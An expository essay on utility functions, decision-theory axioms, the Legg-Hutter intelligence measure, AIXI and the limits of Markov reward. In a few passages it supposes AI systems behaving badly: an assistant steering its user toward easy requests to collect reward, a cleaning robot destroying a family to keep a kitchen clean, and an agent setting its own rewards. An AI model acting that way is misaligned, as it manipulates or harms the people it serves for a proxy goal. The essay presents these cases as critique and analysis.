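# Utility functions, general intelligence and open-ended goals

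## What a utility function is and what is claimed for it

A utility function assigns one number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists use utility functions to model what people choose, philosophers use them to work out what a rational person ought to choose, and AI researchers use them to specify what a machine should aim at. All three groups treat the agent (whatever does the choosing) as a maximiser that picks the option with the highest number, or the highest average number when the results are uncertain.

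Some goals are easy to write as utility functions. "Win this chess game" has three outcomes, and the rules of chess determine when the game is over and which outcome has occurred. A win can be given a value of 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, although the value of a draw is a choice, and a player who needs a win to take the tournament would put it close to 0. "Learn biology" is harder because there is no point at which the learning is complete. Someone would have to list the states of knowledge a learner might reach, most of which a beginner could not even describe, and then decide whether a good grasp of genetics with no ecology is better than the reverse. An exam mark would supply a number, but a student can raise it without learning much biology.

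The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* opens with a decision about whether to pursue a biology degree, which may lead to a lucrative job or to unemployment and debt. The decision fits the model easily, but only because the model assigns utilities to those outcomes and treats studying biology as just a means to them.

### From a ranking to a number

An outcome is a complete description of how things turn out, at the level of detail the model uses. For example, if an agent values having a tennis racquet more at the tennis courts than at the beach, the outcome must include where the agent is as well as whether it has a racquet. A preference relation ranks options. For any two options it covers, it specifies which one the agent considers at least as good as the other. If the agent considers each at least as good as the other, it is indifferent between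 them.

When nothing is uncertain, a ranking of outcomes can be turned into numbers by giving better outcomes larger numbers. These numbers represent only the order, so their averages are meaningless. Suppose a writer ranks a finished novel above a draft, and a draft above nothing. The numbers 10, 6 and 0 fit that order, and so do 10, 3 and 0. If she can have either a certain draft or a coin toss between the novel and nothing, the coin toss averages 5 on both sets of numbers, which is less than the draft's 6 on the first set but more than its 3 on the second.

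The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem in their work of 1944. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* recounts, they used an idea that Frank Ramsey had put forward in 1926, which was to let the agent's own attitude to gambles fix the spacing between the numbers. They placed four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences among gambles:

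- Completeness: for any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent who holds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, holds A at least as good as C.
- Independence: an agent who prefers A to B still does so after someone mixes each of them with the same chance of some third option C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

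Their theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent always ranks options by expected utility. Expected utility is the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For an option $L$ that leads to outcome $o_k$ with probability $p_k$,

$$EU(L)=\sum_k p_k\,u(o_k).$$

The numbers are unique only up to scale and zero point. Multiplying them all by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to them all, does not change the preferences they represent.

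For the writer, we can set the utility of the novel at 1 and of nothing at 0, because the scale and zero point are arbitrary. The draft's utility is then the probability at which she would be indifferent between being sure of a draft and taking a gamble that gives her the novel with that probability and nothing otherwise. Continuity guarantees that such a probability exists. If it is 60%, the draft has a utility of 0.6. Now suppose a plan for the year gives her a 50% chance of the novel, a 40% chance of a draft and a 10% chance of nothing. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.74, which is more than 0.6, so she should prefer the plan to being sure of a draft.

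Averaging is the right operation because of independence. The writer is indifferent between a draft and a 60% chance of the novel, so she can replace the draft in the plan with that chance without making the plan better or worse. If she also treats a gamble on a gamble as a single gamble with the probabilities multiplied out, the plan now leads to the novel with probability 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.74, and otherwise to nothing. She is therefore indifferent between the plan and a 74% chance of the novel.

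Multiplying her numbers by 50 and adding 10 turns them into 60, 40 and 10. The plan then scores 47, which is still above the draft. But the ratio of the novel's number to the draft's changes from 1.67 to 1.5, so it can't show that the novel is "worth" some multiple of the draft. Nor does a 0.6 for her and a 0.6 for another writer mean that the two care equally. Utility in this sense records preference, whereas Jeremy Bentham and other early utilitarians used the word to mean pleasure. Someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on dinners has a utility function too.

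All this depends on the axioms, and critics have disputed each of them. Completeness matters most for a goal like learning biology. The decision theory entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether anyone need be able to compare making two more people literate with enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. Having no answer is different from being indifferent, as one might be between an apple and a banana. A learner might well have no view on whether a sure grasp of cell biology is better than a 60% chance of understanding evolution, but a utility function for "learn biology" presupposes an answer to that and every similar question.

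The French economist Maurice Allais published a famous counterexample to independence in 1953. In one version, which uses a hundred lottery tickets, people first choose between a certain $2,400 and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many take the certain sum. They then choose between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33 tickets, with nothing on the rest, and many of the same people choose the $2,500 gamble. No utility function fits both choices. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first choice implies that $0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500)$ and the second implies the opposite. Decision theorists still disagree about whether the people are making a mistake or the axiom is wrong.

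The objection to continuity seems weaker than the other two. Some people insist that they would accept no chance of death, however small, for $10, but the same people would cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a $10 note.

### Acting over time

The writer's plan was a single choice, but most agents act repeatedly. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes repeated action in a very general form, using terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from numerical rewards. The environment is whatever the agent acts on and receives observations from. A history is the full sequence of the agent's observations and actions so far. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation, possibly by assigning probabilities to several actions. In a given environment, the policy determines how likely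 each history is, so choosing a policy means choosing a gamble over histories. The four axioms then apply with histories as the outcomes, and the theorem yields a utility for each whole history.

A reward function instead gives a number at each step, and the agent aims to maximize the total over time. Later rewards often count for less. Rewards of 2, −1, 0 and 4 add up to 5, but if each step of delay shrinks a reward by a tenth, the total is about 4.02. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, stress that a single reward of, say, 7 means nothing by itself. Like a utility, it gets its meaning from the preferences that the whole set of numbers represents.

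Total reward and utility can rank the same histories differently. Suppose a writer produces one page a day, each step contains only that day's page, and every page earns a reward of 1. Three hundred pages of one novel then earn a total of 300, and so do the opening pages of three hundred abandoned novels. A utility function over whole histories can rate the novel far higher because it can depend on how the pages fit together.

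Bowling and colleagues also show how to convert such a utility into rewards. At each step, pay the agent the change in utility that the step brought about:

$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h),$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $h\cdot t$ is that history with the new step $t$ added. The payments add up to the right total, but whoever makes them has, in general, to remember the entire history. Standard reinforcement learning uses Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, and some goals do not fit into that form.

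### Four claims that need four arguments

People often conflate four claims about this model, each of which needs its own argument: that a utility function can describe what agents do, that a rational agent must maximise expected utility, that engineers should give machines goals in the form of utility functions, and that intelligence is success at maximising.

The descriptive claim is nearly empty if nothing restricts the outcomes. Any agent maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the history in which it does what it actually did and 0 to every other history. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is true even of an "agent" that does nothing. Fixing the outcomes beforehand, for instance as sums of money, and predicting choices from them gives the claim more content, but it is then sometimes false, as people's choices between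 Allais's lotteries show.

Machine-learning researchers who infer preferences from human behaviour usually use a looser version, Boltzmann rationality, in which people are more likely, but not certain, to choose better options. The probability of a choice $c$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)])$. When $\beta$ is 0, the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, they become almost certain to choose the best option. At $\beta = 10$, the writer would pick a sure draft (0.6) over the coin toss for a novel (0.5) about 73% of the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from the optimum in systematic ways, such as giving extra weight to losses, which random noise does not capture.

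A good fit would still not show that the agent has a utility function inside it. The encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* treats expected utility as a way of assessing the results of decision procedures. Rational people act as if they maximise it, but they need not calculate anything. Jean Hampton, Lyle Zynda and other philosophers go further. They argue that anyone who fits the expected-utility description also fits other descriptions, on which that person does not maximise expected utility, and that the theorem gives no reason to think the first description is the true one.

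The claim that rational agents must be maximisers is about how agents ought to choose, so the mistakes of real people do not refute it. It follows from the theorem only if the axioms are themselves requirements of rationality. One defence of the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent would accept one by one but that leaves it worse off by its own standards. Many philosophers still reject completeness as a requirement, because they think rationality governs the judgements people make but does not require them to make one about everything. Most decision theorists require only that the gaps in an agent's preferences could be filled without contradiction. The axioms also do not determine which outcomes an agent should want.

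Many researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, accept the design claim. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reports that 87% of the papers in its sample used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly, though this is not evidence that the practice is a good one. The better argument for it is convenience. Abel and Ho note that Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, a family of methods that finds good policies by working out the value of each situation from the values of those that can follow it.

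Against this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an assistant that is rewarded for carrying out its user's requests and adds up that reward across requests, which gives it an incentive to steer the user towards easy ones. They would rather build systems whose preferences are complete within a task but incomplete across tasks. This may or may not work for very capable systems, but a machine built for limited jobs does not need to rank everything, so even someone convinced that rational people maximise can still question whether to design machines that way.

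The last claim concerns the definition of intelligence. The computer scientist John McCarthy called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and the universal intelligence measure turns a similar idea into a formula by scoring an agent on the reward it earns across many environments. Bowling and colleagues point out that if McCarthy was right and maximising reward captures everything people mean by goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Either premise could be false. A student who sets out to learn biology and decides halfway through to spend her life studying ants has changed her goal, and a score for success at the original goal doesn't measure whether the change was intelligent. A defender can reply that she was serving some larger goal all along, but must then say what that goal was and how to put numbers on it.

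## Intelligence defined as the ability to earn reward

In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, written for lay readers, McCarthy (2007) defined intelligence as the "computational part" of the ability to achieve goals. He specified the computational part because money and muscle also help people achieve goals but are not forms of intelligence. The next question on his list was whether anyone had a solid definition that did not refer to human intelligence. He answered "Not yet," because researchers could not say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. He thought of intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, some of which programmers understood well enough to build.

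McCarthy's definition also leaves open what it takes to have a goal. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, and one could call that its goal. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, discussed this example in an essay on the definition. According to Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, he borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answer that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to understand its behaviour as pursuing one.

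In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter tried to supply the kind of definition that McCarthy thought was missing. They started from ten definitions of human intelligence, including one by Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905. These definitions describe someone dealing with an environment and succeeding at something there. They also stress learning, which implies that the person does not know the environment in advance. Legg and Hutter condensed the ten definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The sentence omits reasoning, planning and memory because Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, whichever ones an agent has.

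An agent also has to find out what its goal is. Building a goal into each agent would limit it to that goal, and explaining the goal in words would exclude every agent that does not understand language. Legg and Hutter therefore give the agent a reward at each step to indicate how well it is doing, as people do when they train animals. In one example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds, and a player who notices this will switch to guessing two.

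### The Legg-Hutter measure

The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, $E$ is a set of environments, and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of $\mu$.

Adding up rewards over time requires deciding how much later rewards should count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step, while another explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 at every step. After 100 steps the first has about 90 and the second 36, but after 1,000 steps the first has about 900 and the second 936. A discount rate would settle which agent is better, but each rate would give a different definition of intelligence, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single one. They therefore admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Such an environment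 has to give smaller and smaller rewards over time, or stop giving them, and how fast this happens determines how far ahead an agent should look.

They illustrate this with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom at step $k$ earns $2^{-k-4}$. Climbing earns nothing but lets the agent slide down at the next step, and sliding down at step $k$ earns $2^{-k}$. An agent that considers only its next reward rests forever and collects 1/16 in total, whereas an agent that looks two steps ahead climbs at every other step and collects 1/3.

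The set $E$ contains every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. These environments can involve chance, since a program can calculate that a coin lands heads half the time even though it cannot predict the tosses.

$K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the environment on a fixed computer called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while most irregular strings of that length have no short program. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits counts eight times as much as one that takes 23.

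The weights must be unequal, because nobody can spread a finite total evenly over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify their weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will say that 10 comes next. The formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 58 is a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Giving simple environments more weight favours agents that also guess the simpler pattern.

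The weights depend on how complex an environment is, which is different from how hard it is. An environment might have an intricate structure and still give every agent the maximum reward, even one that does nothing.

AIXI, an agent Hutter had described in 2000, gets the highest possible score by construction. It starts with the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$ as its beliefs about which environment it is in, updates them on everything it observes, and always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. It is an expected-utility maximiser whose outcomes are histories and whose utilities are total rewards.

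No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute $K$ in general. Schmidhuber (2006) nevertheless welcomed it as a yardstick for practical systems. The same difficulty makes it hard to build a practical test from Legg and Hutter's measure, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge. Legg and Hutter had suggested a workaround in which environment programs are generated at random, the agent is run in each, and the results are weighted by program length.

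Specialized systems score poorly on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, earned high reward at chess and almost none elsewhere. If the shortest program for chess took 500 bits, even a perfect record would add only $2^{-500}$ to its score. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still play well, but engineers would have had to rework Deep Blue.

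However, high scorers are not always the best choice for a particular job. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would start out knowing nothing about roads. Google's self-driving system would be much safer, although it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

### Where the goals are

The formula has no symbol for a goal. The agent's goal in each environment is to collect the rewards the environment gives, so changing the rewards makes a different environment. For example, the coin game could use the same two coins but reward wrong guesses. With fair coins, the best guess would then be zero or two, each of which is wrong three times out of four. An agent that does well in both games has worked out from the rewards what each one requires, and the measure counts this as generality. The measure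 gives no credit for choosing a goal, so a player who stopped trying to win and studied how coins tumble would only lose points.

Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate model would separate the goal from the environment, because the universe has no built-in rewards for particular agents and people experience pain and pleasure internally. This model would add a third part, a goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. The goal system would be outside the agent's control, because an agent that set its own rewards could give itself the maximum at every step. Legg and Hutter decided that including the goal system in the environment was enough for their purposes. In both models the agent receives its goal from outside, and some critics object that a definition of this kind presupposes goals.

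Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe a twin of AIXI that minimises expected reward and so gets the lowest possible score under this definition. They note that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high, because replacing each reward $r$ with $1-r$ turns a minimiser into a maximiser. The twin has to learn as much about where the rewards are to avoid them as AIXI does to earn them. Most people would say the two agents are equally intelligent but want different things.

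Legg and Hutter argue that if an agent had no goal at all, any intelligence it had would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This argument does not cover the twin, whose failures are far too consistent to be accidents. One could perhaps defend the measure as meant only for agents that are trying to earn reward, but then it compares skill only among agents that share that aim.

The mathematics behind AIXI does not require an agent to aim for reward. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* starts from an agent that maximises a utility function over histories and obtains AIXI by setting the utility of each history to its latest reward. Someone could use a different utility function and keep the rest of the mathematics. Leike and Hutter mention Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which aim to learn about their environment. Such an agent could reason as well as AIXI and still score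 lower on the Legg-Hutter measure in environments where the actions that gain knowledge differ from those that earn reward.

Schmidhuber proposes rewarding an agent for improvements in its own predictions, so that it seeks out regularities it has not yet learned. He argues that art and creativity are by-products of this curiosity. Legg and Hutter expect that creativity, suitably defined, would help an agent adapt to difficult environments, but they would regard it as irrelevant to their purpose to the extent that it made no measurable difference to performance.

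### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose there were only three environments, A, B and C, with shortest programs of one, two and three bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The specialist in this table does very well in A and badly in B and C, and the generalist does fairly well in all three.

| | A | B | C | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
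| Specialist | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.2625 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5125 | 0.5875 |

With the first set of weights, the specialist scores slightly higher than the generalist, with 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.525. With the weights reversed, the generalist scores more than twice as much as the specialist, although neither agent has changed.

Changing the reference machine can reverse the weights like this. A reference machine is like a programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the program for chess is one word long, and in most other languages it takes pages. Mathematicians who use Kolmogorov complexity do not usually worry about this, because any universal machine can simulate any other with a fixed translation program, so switching machines adds at most a constant number of bits to any complexity. But in the Legg-Hutter measure the complexity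 is an exponent, so a constant number of bits becomes a constant factor in the weights. In the toy case, A went from one bit to three, which divided its weight by four, and C went from three bits to one, which multiplied its weight by four.

Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could change how agents rank against each other. Leike and Hutter showed how large this effect can be. They start with any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing. They then construct an environment that behaves just like the usual mixture of all environments while the agent keeps to that policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Finally, they choose the weights so that this environment outweighs everything else. An AIXI with these weights begins almost certain that any departure leads to "hell", their name for zero reward forever.

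AIXI also never finds out whether hell exists, because an agent that keeps to the policy observes the same things either way. Suppose the punishing environment has 100 times the weight of all the others combined. Departing from the policy then has an expected value of at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, so AIXI will keep to the policy as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 by doing so. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, this prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

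On this measure, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, even with an ordinary reference machine. For any given AIXI, there is also a reference machine on which it scores nearly 0 while other agents score nearly 1. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, gets nearly the top score on some reference machine.

One agent would rank above another whatever the weights were if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A generalist that beat the specialist in A, B and C would meet this condition. But Leike and Hutter prove that no agent meets it in the full set of environments. At the first point where two policies choose different actions, some environment gives full reward forever for one action and nothing for the other, and another environment does the opposite. Each policy therefore beats the other in some environment,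 so their ranking always depends on the weights.

An obvious objection is that these reference machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter proposed limiting the machine's complexity, and they expected, but did not prove, that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but no one has a satisfactory account of what a natural one would be. Markus Müller looked for one by studying how easily machines simulate one another, but his method gave no answer.

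Another idea is to require that the machine and some standard machine can simulate each other with short programs, but then someone has to choose the standard. The requirement would also exclude little. With a threshold of 0.01, the dogmatic machine can simulate the ordinary one with only 7 extra bits. The ordinary machine can simulate the dogmatic one with a program little longer than a description of the ordinary machine, the threshold and the policy, and the policy "do nothing" has a very short description.

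Another reply is to repair the agent. AIXI stays dogmatic because it explores too little. Tor Lattimore designed an agent, BayesExp, that explores more and comes close to the best achievable reward on average over time, whatever the reference machine. To do this, it must take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard after falling into a trap, because it only has to do as well as possible from where it is, even if it cannot escape and almost no reward is available. A better agent also leaves the weights in the measure dependent on the reference machine.

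*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This seems reasonable, but it still requires some other way to weight the environments. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) likewise reports that a bad choice of weights can stop AIXI from ever coming to act optimally.

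In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in treating definitions of this sort as more or less satisfactory rather than true or false. Carnap wanted them to be exact, fruitful, simple and reasonably close to how people already use the word being defined. The Legg-Hutter formula is more exact than McCarthy's definition, but it yields a number only after someone has chosen a reference machine. That choice amounts to a judgement about which tasks matter, which the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

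### Reward is enough

The Legg-Hutter measure scores agents across many environments. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, suggest that a single environment might be enough if it is rich enough. Their hypothesis is that we can explain intelligence, and the abilities that go with it, by how they help an agent to earn as much reward as possible. These abilities include perception, language, social intelligence, generalisation and imitation. Many AI researchers had instead given each ability its own objective. Lecturers at McGill University give the examples of recognising objects for perception and predicting the next word for language, and say that this approach made great progress in separate areas but had difficulty combining the results.

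The hypothesis in *Reward is enough* is easy to confuse with the reward hypothesis, which teaching slides from McGill University (2022) attribute to Sutton and Michael Littman. The reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising total reward. *Reward is enough* makes a claim about abilities, so someone could believe that some goals can't be expressed as maximising reward and still expect pursuing a simple reward to produce intelligence.

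The main example is a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness. To earn as much as possible, it has to tell dirty utensils from clean ones, handle them and remember where they are. It would do better still if it could predict messes from conversation or persuade the children to make fewer. The designers specify only cleanliness, but all these abilities help the robot earn that reward in a family kitchen.

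This argument makes a conceptual claim and an empirical one. The conceptual claim is that if earning the most reward in some environment requires an ability, then an agent that earns the most has that ability. This is close to a truism, and the argument depends on whether the environment does require the ability. A rich environment doesn't necessarily do so. Legg and Hutter describe an intricate one that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The empirical claim is that agents that learn by trial and error could acquire most of these abilities. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) complains that the paper offers no specific evidence for this, merely repeats that reward would be enough, and presents a thesis so vague that it hardly means anything. The McGill lecturers described the paper as a thought experiment, which may be the fairest way to read it.

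Glukhov (2022) objects in *Reward is not enough* that the kitchen robot could maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family, because the kitchen would then stay clean forever. To prevent this, designers have to impose constraints and revise them when the family gets a parakeet or a baby. Silver and colleagues could answer that the constraints belong in the reward. Glukhov replies that an intelligent human then has to put them there, so the simple reward is not sufficient by itself.

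This seems right as an objection to the design. It is less clearly an objection to the claim about intelligence, since a robot that carried out such a plan would need good perception and a lot of planning. But it does refute the claim that the robot must acquire every ability on the list, because a robot with no family to deal with needs no social intelligence.

Glukhov also argues that real rewards conflict and do not come in a common unit. He gives an example from the senses, where nerve cells send the same signal through several channels to reduce errors. Using $N$ channels leaves an error that shrinks as $f^N$ but costs energy in proportion to $N$, so the value of the arrangement is roughly

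$$R(N)=-\alpha f^N-\beta N.$$

With $f=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, two channels are best if the penalty per channel is $\beta=0.01$, but three are best if it is 0.001. The best number depends on the exchange rate between errors and energy, which differs between species. Glukhov concludes that every such case is a specialised problem and not an instance of a single reward. A defender can reply that an animal's exchange rate is whatever helps it leave more offspring, so the environment has already set it. This reply works reasonably well for animals, but an engineer who builds a robot has to set the rate.

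In the same discussion, Glukhov distinguishes optimisations from inventions. Gradual tuning might lead from one channel to three, but he cannot imagine it leading to block codes, which protect a large block of data with a small summary that helps reconstruct damaged parts. He thinks only humans invent such things and an agent trained on a single reward never could. He offers no proof of this limit, and the people who invented block codes are themselves products of evolution, which Silver and colleagues regard as an example of reward at work.

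Evolution is the most important case because it is the one process known to have produced human intelligence. Silver and colleagues suggest reproductive success as one possible reward that drove it. Glukhov answers that reproduction is necessary for evolution but is not its objective, because much genetic change is neutral and the process has no direction. He adds that plants are the most successful organisms on Earth by biomass, with bacteria a distant second. Biomass is a poor measure of reproductive success, but the example still counts against the claim that a simple reward in a rich environment must produce intelligence. Plants and bacteria have lived on the same planet as humans, under the same selection, and have done very well without language or social reasoning. Silver and colleagues can accept that a rich environment and a simple reward are at most sometimes enough, but they then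 need to explain which environments require intelligence and which do not.

Glukhov also complains that the hypothesis revives behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by stimuli and reinforcement. Silver and colleagues had said that their agents differ because they can build and use an internal state. Glukhov replies that even radical behaviourists accepted inner states but gave them little part in explaining behaviour, and that behaviourism declined because psychologists could not explain behaviour without referring to what goes on inside the mind. This counts against using reward as a complete explanation of what people do, but it does not show that training on reward fails to produce the relevant kind of inner life.

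His examples from human life are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. He argues that the typical innovator can expect a negligible reward or even a small loss, because the rest of society captures most of the benefit, yet some people commit themselves to innovating anyway. Counting a sense of calling as part of the reward would make the hypothesis fit whatever an innovator did, because nobody could say in advance what she was maximising. Literature raises the same problem, since an author may sacrifice a great deal to write and get no reward, immediate or distant. Silver and colleagues could reply that reward explains where the ability came from and need not explain each use of it. Our ancestors may have gained from telling stories, and a writer today may use that inheritance on a novel that earns her nothing. Reward might then explain her ability to write the novel, but not why she made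 it her goal.

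## Which goals a reward function can express

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of the rewards an agent receives, each a single number. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal and what can determine the reward. Bowling and colleagues defined each phrase of the hypothesis precisely, then worked out which goals satisfy it.

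Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference relation over gambles on histories. The agent ranks one policy above another if, from some point in time onwards, it prefers the histories that the first is likely to produce. A reward function expresses the goal if ranking all policies by total reward gives the same order. The most demanding requirement is that the reward be Markov, meaning it depends only on the latest step. The four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms guarantee a utility for each whole history, but splitting that utility into Markov rewards requires a fifth axiom, which they call temporal $\gamma$-indifference.

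### The fifth axiom

Suppose the same step $t$ comes before two different histories, $A$ and $B$, and write $t\cdot A$ for $t$ followed by $A$. The axiom requires the agent to prefer $t\cdot A$ to $t\cdot B$ exactly $\gamma(t)$ times as strongly as it prefers $A$ to $B$. The discount $\gamma(t)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step but not on what follows it. Bowling and colleagues express strength of preference through gambles, so the axiom itself does not mention utilities:

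$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

The sign $\sim$ means that the agent is indifferent.

With a discount of 1, both sides are fair coin tosses. On the left, the agent gets either $A$ after a one-step delay or $B$ at once. On the right, it gets either $B$ after the delay or $A$ at once. The agent goes through step $t$ with the same probability on both sides, so they differ only in which history is delayed. The agent must be indifferent between the two sides, even if it much prefers one history to the other.

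For example, suppose the step is an hour in a queue, worth −1, and the histories are a concert worth 10 and a visit to the dentist worth −5. At even odds, delaying the concert gives an average of (9 − 5)/2 = 2, and delaying the dentist gives (10 − 6)/2 = 2. An agent that discounts whatever follows the queue by a tenth would get 1.5 from delaying the concert and 2.25 from delaying the dentist. It still satisfies the axiom with $\gamma(t)=0.9$, because the delayed event then has a probability of about 53% rather than 50%, and both options average 1.84.

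The Markov Reward Theorem of Bowling and colleagues is that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if some utility function represents it and has the form

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The proof that the axioms are sufficient is short. Let the empty history have utility 0, and let $r(t)$ be the utility of the step $t$ alone. Substituting $h$ for $A$ and the empty history for $B$ in the axiom, then replacing each side by its expected utility, gives the equation above. Applying this equation repeatedly turns the utility of any history into a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient procedure for recovering the rewards and discounts from the preferences.

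The axiom excludes goals in which an early step reverses the agent's preference between possible continuations. For example, a writer would rather follow the opening page of a detective story with a clue than with a recipe, but she would prefer the recipe after the opening page of a cookbook. A discount can weaken or remove her preference between the two continuations, but it cannot reverse it.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

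An agent alternates between a left room and a right room, whatever it does. In each room it presses one of two buttons, A or B, and its task is to press the same button in both rooms. With the left room's button listed first, the good policies are AA and BB, and the bad ones are AB and BA.

Let $w_L$ and $w_R$ be the number of visits to each room, with later visits discounted. These are the same for every policy, because the buttons do not affect where the agent goes. The value of pressing $x$ on the left and $y$ on the right is therefore

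$$V(xy)=w_L\,r(L,x)+w_R\,r(R,y).$$

Adding up the good policies gives

$$V(AA)+V(BB)=w_L\,[r(L,A)+r(L,B)]+w_R\,[r(R,A)+r(R,B)].$$

Adding up AB and BA gives the same four rewards with the same weights, so

$$V(AA)+V(BB)=V(AB)+V(BA).$$

If both good policies, AA and BB, were better than both bad ones, AB and BA, the combined value of the good policies would be larger than that of the bad ones. It never is, so no Markov reward expresses the task. For instance, if the agent visits each room once and gets a reward of 1 for every A, then AA scores 2, BB scores 0, and AB and BA score 1 each. Increasing the reward for B raises BB's score, but it also raises the scores of AB and BA.

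Whether a reward function can express a goal can also depend on whether the acceptable policies must be equally good. Suppose every policy is acceptable except BB. If AA, AB and BA must all tie for best, the equation forces BB to tie with them, so no reward function works. If those three only have to beat BB, a reward of 1 for each A is enough.

### Tasks, algorithms and experiments

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses the opposite of this task, in which the agent must act differently in the two states. In the paper, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward function. Her task can take three forms. She can divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, rank policies while leaving some pairs unranked, or rank the sequences of states and actions that Bob might go through. For example,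 she might rank sequences that safely reach the goal in under thirty steps above those that only reach a subgoal in under twenty.

For each form, Abel and colleagues prove that there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward works. In the mirror-image example, none works even if Alice can change the discount or how actions move Bob. In a more familiar case, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever one it picks. All four such policies are acceptable, but no Markov reward makes all four better than every policy that mixes directions.

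Another of their counterexamples, in which Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he never reaches, seems less troubling. Rewards cannot distinguish two policies that differ only in that state. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences from the start because the two policies produce the same histories. This is reasonable if a goal is about what happens, though someone who cares about an agent's character might disagree.

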